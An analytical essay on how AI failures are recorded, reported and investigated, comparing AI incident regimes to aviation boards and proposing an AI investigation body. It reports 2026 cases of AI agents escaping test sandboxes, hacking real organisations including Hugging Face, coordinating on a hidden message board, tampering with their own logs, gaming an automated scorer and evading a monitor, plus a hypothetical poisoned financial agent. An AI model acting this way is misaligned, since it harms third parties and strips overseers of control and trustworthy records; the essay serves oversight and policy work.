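The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, and a leaderboard of contributors encourages people to submit more, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that looks for cases in reputable news outlets. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts cases from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of harm.

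These collections now list thousands of incidents, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that they capture only a fraction of the harm AI does. Because they rely on the press, they contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread ones. For example, they will probably include a fatal crash involving a self-driving car but miss a program that slightly underrates thousands of job applicants.

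The totals are also hard to interpret, for much the same reasons NASA gives about the reports it collects from pilots. A rise might mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, they found two entries for 2024, covering two conversations, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated covered about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. Of those 12, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The three composites presumably account for most of the 2025 total, so even when outsiders keep the record, an estimate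 drawn from it can depend heavily on what a company chooses to publish.

### What the law requires companies to report

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting a "serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system. A company has two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies, and 15 days otherwise.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies only to developers of the most powerful models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 2027. An earlier version would have covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did a billion dollars in damage, but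 legislators replaced this with California's definition. Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Record | What counts | Near misses | Who receives reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Yes | The database's editors | The full entry |
| OECD monitor | Harm to people, infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment | Lists potential dangers as "hazards" | Nobody; it searches the news | The full entry |
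| EU AI Act | Death, other serious harm, serious disruption of infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | No | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for the riskiest general-purpose models | Nothing that the law requires |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and some deception of the developer | Only the deception | Office of Emergency Services | No individual reports |
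| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | State officials | Nothing that the law requires |

California exempts the reports from its public records law, according to the text on CounselStack. Legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with redactions, CalMatters (2025) reported. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the state's website, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

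Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might explain how to repeat an attack. But a report that no other developer can read does little to prevent the same accident elsewhere. Under California's system, a state office would have a copy of the report, but other AI companies could still know as little about a near miss as TWA knew about United's in 1974.

### Models that broke out of their tests

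Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack, often by asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a simulated computer network. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed.

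Anthropic started looking for incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Within a day, a search of 141,006 test runs turned up the first three. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, only a week after it started looking, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed. Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, which happened in January 2026, until August.

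The search missed the fourth because it did not include some transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Staff found them while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so preparing for an outside investigation improved the company's own record. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were simulated. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and added clues that the systems were real. The model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways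 that let them continue. It also said that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Better-sealed tests were the main remedy under the first explanation, but the second also calls for better models.

In a larger case in July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents, which are AI systems working on tasks by themselves, had exchanged 70,000 messages on a makeshift message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

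Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it on July 16, attributing it to an autonomous AI system (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs well before that. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading the response didn't know about the board. Their repair happened to erase it, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had built another one. ICI had the same trouble in 1968, when one of its sites repeated an accident that people at another site 200 yards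 away already understood.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

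### Why California did not get a report

A state official told legislators on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. No one had died or been injured, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

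The exclusion may be narrower than that. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It exempts only tests designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Sixteen days after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had also run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had not designed the test to elicit tampering. The state could still answer that the risk of catastrophe had not increased enough, and the law gives little guidance on how much is enough.

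OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Office of Emergency Services replied to criticism by saying that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is fair for ordinary hacking but strange for a model that escapes from its developer and attacks a third party, which is much closer to what lawmakers were worried about.

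### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's statement, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the report.

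On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood later corrected this account. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers obtained by cheating.

But the researchers concentrated on one week in July, although the trouble had begun in May. Mission Local reported that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. OpenAI's own report omits the instructions the company gave the agents, as Forlini notes. Outsiders can therefore learn very little about what managers knew in June, though they can learn a good deal about what the agents did in July.

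This is nearly the reverse of the NTSB's party system, because the company controlled the investigation and borrowed the outsiders.

Anthropic has offered METR more access, under an agreement that runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check Anthropic's interpretation of the worst case. In July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had attacked.

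California's attorney general is investigating the OpenAI case and may be able to ask the questions that METR agreed not to ask. Members of Congress have also demanded records, but have had little success so far.

### The case for letting companies investigate themselves

Companies report failures much faster than boards do. Anthropic told the public within a week of starting its search, and OpenAI published a technical report 36 days after admitting responsibility. The NTSB aims to report in one to two years. By then an AI company may have replaced the model several times, and a careful report about it could be mostly of historical interest.

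Companies also know more about their own systems than outsiders do. Only Anthropic could easily rerun its unreleased research model, examine the model's internal activity and search hundreds of millions of private transcripts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's general approach on similar grounds. It argues that much of the expertise is inside the companies and that rules written too early may lock in bad policies. The state therefore lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies say.

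Companies can also act immediately and take steps that no board could have ordered. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to safety work.

I find the argument about speed persuasive when applied to the first few weeks after a failure. Both companies' first explanations were partly wrong, but both published corrections within two months. A slower investigator would have left other developers without a warning in the meantime.

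It is less persuasive about causes outside the model. An AI company, like a hospital that blames a nurse, may find it easier to explain what its model did wrong than what its managers did. OpenAI admitted that the early signs should have led it to respond sooner, but nobody independent has established why it didn't.

Disclosures by some companies also don't show what others have left undisclosed. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The Hugging Face case came to light partly because the victim was a technology company with good defences. Anthropic's victims were less observant and might still not know if Anthropic had kept quiet.

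### Recording, retaining, retrieving and acting on AI incidents

Recording is the weakest of the four tasks of memory for near misses. Sidhu and colleagues observe that other high-risk industries routinely collect them, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. The day before it accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing software. The disclosure was useful, but the incident became public only because OpenAI chose to report it.

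Automatic monitoring could record far more than employees would report, but it has gaps, and human reports still matter. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as only a simulation. Its newer live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

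Public databases retain news stories well enough, but an investigator would also want transcripts, internal messages and the model itself. OpenAI has preserved the main model involved in the attack, encrypting it and restricting access, but OpenAI decides how long to keep it unless a court or regulator intervenes. The agents also tampered with their logs, a problem crash investigators don't have because aircraft don't alter their own flight recorders.

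Retrieval of past cases is patchy. The AI Incident Database offers several ways of classifying cases, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection, so a search by cause will miss some cases. In Europe, reports go to different authorities, none of which is required to combine them. The best example of retrieval in 2026 happened without using an incident database. Anthropic read OpenAI's announcement, searched its own files, and later built a test for its models based partly on the Hugging Face attack.

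The companies have also acted on what they learned. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If a severe alert goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Anthropic has set conditions that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

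These rules are sensible, but they are about as secure as ICI's rule on slip-plates was in 1928. A later manager could relax the 30-minute limit because false alarms were using too much computing time. Under SB 53, the attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a company that wrote the limit into its framework would find it harder to drop quietly. But the company writes the framework and can revise it. Unlike an airline or a chemical plant after a serious accident, the company has no numbered recommendation from an outside board that stays open until someone checks the work.

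## What would an AI investigation body need in order to hold lessons?

Proposals for a public body that investigates AI failures go back at least ten years. Writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board. He modelled it on the NTSB, but also wanted experts to review important systems before launch and monitor them in use. In 2026, after AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, members of Congress put forward at least six plans in five months.

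### Who would investigate, and who would give orders

Senator Ed Markey's bill would create the board most like the NTSB. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with five members, no more than three from one party. The president would appoint them to five-year terms, with Senate confirmation. The board could subpoena witnesses, hire engineers and malware analysts, and look into gaps in federal regulation, but it would not assign legal fault. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described another bill for a board, which came with proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents.

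A July 2026 bill from Senator Warner's office would put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the Commerce Department's standards institute. Officials such as the commerce secretary and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA would choose its members.

Other plans would strengthen regulators. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would receive incident reports and write rules for the largest developers, according to Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

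Three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The act would require developers to report incidents, set civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. States could still pass stricter laws. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January will have to be reintroduced.

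An earlier plan covers more of the steps from a failure to a fix. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and require every relevant company to make improvements. Ortega borrowed from the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, arguing that the worst AI accidents could also kill thousands of people in a short time. That is a good reason for some kind of incident regime, but a similar death toll doesn't mean the same kind of investigation would work.

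### What would a company have to report?

The NTSB seldom has trouble finding out about a plane crash, but AI failures are easier to miss. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic first contacted about its models' break-ins had noticed anything. An AI board would therefore depend on a legal duty to report failures. That duty would have to cover near misses for other companies to get the kind of warning that TWA never got in 1974.

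Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a company's "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a powerful model does not pose an unacceptable danger. The company would write this case before releasing the model. For example, it might claim that the model cannot help a technical user with no security expertise to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. If such a user did this with the model's help, the company would have to report it even if nobody came to harm.

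The definition covers near misses without anyone having to list them in advance. But the company writes the claims, so it could avoid reports by keeping its claims vague, unless somebody outside could send a vague case back. Ortega also limits the plan to publicly released models, while the 2026 break-outs happened during tests, some of them with unreleased models. He notes that companies could in principle write cases for models they use internally, and after 2026 that looks essential. If OpenAI had claimed in such a case that its test environment was sealed, it would have had to report to the government in late May, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

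Congress would do well to define a reportable AI incident itself. In 2022 it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act contains four definitions of a "critical safety incident", three of which require no harm. It would give companies 72 hours to report one, down from 15 days in an earlier bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

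Markey's board would have a narrower scope, reviewing hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, along with near misses. A lawyer might be able to argue that this covers the Hugging Face incident, but probably not a chatbot that encouraged someone to harm themselves.

A short reporting deadline does little if it starts only when the company discovers the problem. OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency in June 2026, and OpenAI found out in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell him until September 10, when it wrote to a general government inbox. A 24-hour rule would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI found out. The law would also have to require companies to look for incidents, because otherwise companies that monitor their models less would have less to report.

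A low threshold would produce a lot of reports. An AI board could sort through them as NASA's analysts do, send alerts about a few, and fully investigate only a handful of cases a year.

### Access that a company cannot refuse

METR and Redwood Research learned a good deal from six days at OpenAI, but they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked. Johnson notes that AI companies generally control the scope, terms and timing of such visits. Unlike the NTSB, the Cyber Safety Review Board had to negotiate for documents and witnesses and could not compel anyone to talk to it.

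Besides the power to subpoena documents, an AI board would need the power to order a developer to run tests on its model, and to watch them. Anthropic changed its mind about Mythos 5 largely because its researchers could rerun the model from partway through the attack, which hardly anyone outside the developer could do. The Air Florida investigators similarly relied on Boeing's engineers to learn how ice would affect a pressure probe.

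Ortega would give investigators extensive access to the model's inputs and outputs, some access to its internals, and the relevant documents and test results. He expected access to the internals mainly to speed up the rest of the investigation, because no tool in early 2025 could reliably explain why a model had produced a particular output. A board would also need the staff's messages to find out what managers knew in June, before the agents' actions in July.

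### Which evidence disappears first

Access is of little use if the evidence no longer exists. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly each disappears, fastest first. They adapted the ranking from the older computer forensics rule that investigators should copy a machine's memory before its disks.

| Evidence | What happens to it | What an investigator would need |
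|---|---|---|
| Memory on the AI chips | New work overwrites it, sometimes within a single request | Recording tools installed beforehand |
| The full text the model was working from, including its instructions and any documents it had retrieved | It usually vanishes when the request ends | A system that logs it each time |
| Messages on their way between an agent and its tools | They are gone once they arrive | Network recording already running |
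| Memory of the host computer | It changes as the software runs | A memory copy, and better software to read it |
| Logs of requests and replies | They last, if anyone turned logging on | A rule that makes companies keep them |
| The document store that the model searches | People add, edit and remove documents | A dated copy |
| Saved records of the agent's actions and memory | They last, if the software saves them | Software that does so by default |
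| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | They are stable | Cooperation from the developer, or an order |
| Training data and the history of the model | They are the most stable of all | Cooperation from the developer, or an order |

People harmed by an AI agent are badly placed to explain what happened. The evidence closest to the event survives only if someone was already recording it. The evidence that lasts longest is often the best guide to the cause, and the developer usually holds it.

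Aviation dealt with this problem by requiring aircraft to carry recorders, and an AI board would need a similar rule. The EU's AI Act contains part of one. It requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how the system was working, and sets rules for keeping the logs. The logs should be stored where the model cannot change them, since OpenAI's agents tampered with theirs.

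An AI service can change even when the model's weights stay the same, and a developer can update or retire the model between a failure and its investigation without telling customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want "model version attestation", a timestamped record that anyone can verify, linking a particular behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Aircraft owners keep similar maintenance records, and airworthiness directives depend on them, because an order to replace a part is useless if nobody knows which aircraft have it. The AI record would have to be hard to fake. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists lying about which model is running as one way a company running a model could defeat oversight.

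### What an investigator can conclude

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial advisory firm that uses an AI agent based on another company's model. The agent can search stored documents, read clients' histories and carry out transactions, subject to some automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction.

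Several things could have gone wrong. Someone might have planted bad examples in the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a job. Someone might have slipped a false document into the store, or hidden instructions in something the agent read. An update might have changed the model, or the checks on transactions might have been too weak.

The developer has full access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call white-box access. It can trace the agent's behaviour to its training data, where it finds the planted examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this conclusion as high confidence.

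The advisory firm has partial (grey-box) access, which covers the prompts, logs and document store but not the model itself. It can show that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and that the policy checks ran as the firm had configured them. These findings narrow the possibilities and support medium confidence.

An outside regulator has no internal access (the black-box position), but it can collect the agent's outputs and build a substitute model that behaves similarly. This is enough to show a pattern of harm, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in something the model read. The regulator then learns that the developer has already updated the model, so the regulator has low confidence in its findings.

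These ratings are illustrations, since the case is invented and nobody has yet tried the method on a large set of real investigations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that tracing a large model's behaviour to its training data is approximate, and that outsiders would find the result hard to reproduce. But the general pattern matches what happened in 2026. METR and Redwood had transcripts and the agents' written reasoning, which is roughly partial access, and they corrected OpenAI's account of what its agents were trying to do. That would have been hard with only Hugging Face's server logs.

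### Keeping investigators apart from regulators and courts

Engineers will say less to someone who can fine their employer or testify against them. A similar concern was the main objection to putting England's health investigators inside the hospital regulator. Under Markey's bill, the board would work independently of regulators' reviews and enforcement.

Warner's board would be less independent. Officials would appoint its members, as they did those of the Cyber Safety Review Board. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would contain both the board and the regulator whose rules the board might need to criticise.

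Congress should also keep an AI board's reports out of damages suits, as it did for the NTSB and the CSB. Victims could still sue using the underlying logs and documents. Some form of safe space for witnesses would help too, particularly for junior engineers who warned a manager and were ignored.

A board that is separate from the courts and only makes recommendations can also act on less certain findings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want findings that can survive a challenge in court, which is a high standard when a model may behave differently each time it runs. The NTSB never found out for certain what ignited the fuel vapour on TWA Flight 800, but it was still right to recommend less flammable tanks.

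### Replies, labels and orders

A recommendation needs a recipient who has to answer it. American law requires the transportation secretary to respond to the NTSB's recommendations, but doesn't require airlines or manufacturers to do so. That omission would matter more in AI, where a few developers could make most of the changes themselves and the United States has no dedicated federal regulator to press them. A law could require the largest developers to reply as well, perhaps within 30 days for urgent recommendations.

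Replies to the board's recommendations should be public, along with the status of each recommendation, which the board should keep up to date. Public criticism led Didion Milling to make promises within about a month, and AI companies care at least as much about their reputations. But publicity did not persuade Yenkin-Majestic, and cameras were not installed in airliner cockpits despite 26 years of open letters, so somebody also needs the power to give orders.

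Ortega would give that power to the agency that investigates. This is odd, because he cites aviation as a model, and aviation separates the two jobs so that nobody has to investigate the effects of their own orders.

It would be better to leave orders to a regulator, such as the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, and require the regulator to decide on each of the board's recommendations by a deadline. The regulator would also need something like an airworthiness directive, which could bind every company running a certain kind of system within days. Two of the plans in Congress include the power to shut down a model, which is useful in an emergency, but no one else would learn from a shutdown how to avoid the same failure.

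### Seats and money

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recognized that the Cyber Safety Review Board was fragile. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written the board into law while keeping it inside the department. Congress did not enact it, and the board lost all its members in January 2025.

A statute would help an AI board survive, but the five-year terms in Markey's bill would do little to stop a president from dismissing its members or leaving their seats empty. The board would need the same safeguards as the CSB, such as letting members stay until their successors take office.

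Setting aside the money for each major investigation at the start would matter more for an AI board than for most boards, because it would regularly criticise some of the country's richest companies and sometimes the government departments that buy from them.

### One failure, from notice to recommendation

Suppose that the advisory firm's agent makes its unauthorised transaction in March 2028, and that a board with all these powers exists.

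A client complains, and the firm confirms the transaction and notifies the board the next morning. The same day, the board orders the firm to copy its logs, prompts and document store, and orders the developer to preserve the model, its settings and its fine-tuning data. The developer can still release the update it had planned for that week, but it has to keep the old version in working order.

The board then sets up working groups, as the NTSB does, with engineers from both companies. One group confirms that the false document cannot explain the agent's behaviour. Another finds the planted examples and has the developer fine-tune a fresh copy of the model without them. The engineers run both copies several hundred times on the same client conversations, because a single run of each would prove little. The original recommends the fraudulent product in about a third of the runs, and the new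 copy almost never does. This difference is good evidence that the planted examples caused the behaviour, even though no conversation plays out exactly as it did in March.

The transaction checks had worked as configured, and they would have let the same payment through if hidden instructions or a bad update had led the agent to request it. A report that stopped at the fine-tuning data would miss this, and its only lesson would be to check that data more carefully. The DC-10's floor had a similar weakness, since vents would have helped no matter why the cargo door came open.

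The board therefore recommends that the developer verify where its fine-tuning data comes from (AI-28-7). It also recommends that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, require that clients confirm an agent's transactions through a channel the agent cannot use (AI-28-8).

The developer changes its procedures within two months. The board's staff check the changes and mark the recommendation "Closed—Acceptable Action". The SEC replies in 90 days that it will propose a rule within a year, and the board marks AI-28-8 "Open—Acceptable Response". Eighteen months later the SEC has proposed nothing, and the board changes the label to "Open—Unacceptable Response".

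In 2030 an agent at another firm, running a different company's model, follows hidden instructions in an email and moves a client's savings. The board reiterates AI-28-8 in its report, and members of Congress ask the SEC why it has not acted on the request in two years. The SEC adopts a rule in 2031. By then the developer has retired the original model and most of the people who worked on it have changed jobs.

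### Objections

AI companies would worry about their secrets, because weights are valuable and easy to copy, and clients' conversations are private. A draft bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have Congress's audit office examine how well companies protect their weights. A board that collected copies of weights would be an attractive target for thieves, but it would rarely need copies, because its investigators could work at the company, as METR's researchers did. It could also publish a recommendation at once and withhold the details of an attack until companies had fixed the weakness. The party system is harder to adopt, since an AI developer could learn a lot from joining an investigation of a competitor, whereas an airline and an engine maker are not direct competitors.

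Expertise is also scarce. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that the field lacks mature tools and trained investigators, and few people would leave an AI company for a government salary. A board would have to borrow experts, as the NTSB does. It would not need many, judging by how much three researchers found out in six days at OpenAI. The draft bill described in Cybersecurity Dive would also create testbeds where federal laboratories and companies examine AI models, and a board could run experiments there. Still, most of the people who know these models best work, or hope to work, for the companies the board would investigate.

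An AI investigation body can still learn from failures that nobody can reproduce, as air crash investigators do. They reproduce crashes only in simulators, whereas an AI investigator can often run the same model hundreds of times, provided that the developer has kept the model and the conditions it ran under. If the developer has not, the body can still look for safeguards that would help whatever the cause.

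The problem of retired models is more serious, because a report that took as long as the NTSB's could be out of date when it appeared. A board could partly address this by issuing urgent recommendations early, as the NTSB did after six weeks about the helicopter route in Washington. It could also focus on what companies carry over from one model to the next, such as how they seal their tests, what they let agents do without permission and who reads the alerts. For example, a new model would not have fixed the poor communication between OpenAI's teams over the agents' message board.

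AI failures also cross borders easily. A company may train a model in one country and run it in another, and the model may harm people in a third. International aviation rules let the country that built an aircraft take part in another country's investigation. French investigators took part in the American inquiry after the French-built ATR-72 crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, although they and the NTSB disagreed about the cause. AI has no comparable rules, and Australia's experience with the general inbox suggests that even basic notice is unreliable. An American board could investigate American developers wherever the harm occurred, which would cover many of the most capable models. It could do little about a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computers abroad. None of the methods Ansari reviewed for overseeing running models was adequate against a technically capable state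 that ran the model itself.

Finally, some people doubt that AI needs a new body. At a House hearing on December 2, 2026, subcommittee members indicated that existing legislation might be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Republicans complained that the federal government was not enforcing the laws it already had (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). They may be right about enforcement, and a regulator could act faster than a board that has to persuade a regulator to act. But an agency that has failed to enforce a law is unlikely to publish a thorough account of why it failed to.

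An insurer has some of a board's strengths, since it loses money when its customers have accidents and can charge careless ones more. But it has no reason to share its files with rival insurers, a near miss costs it nothing, and it may not have to pay for harm to people who have no claim against its customer. Insurers would be more useful as readers of a board's work. If they could look up which developers had left recommendations open, they might raise those developers' premiums, which would give the developers a reason to act before a regulator intervened.
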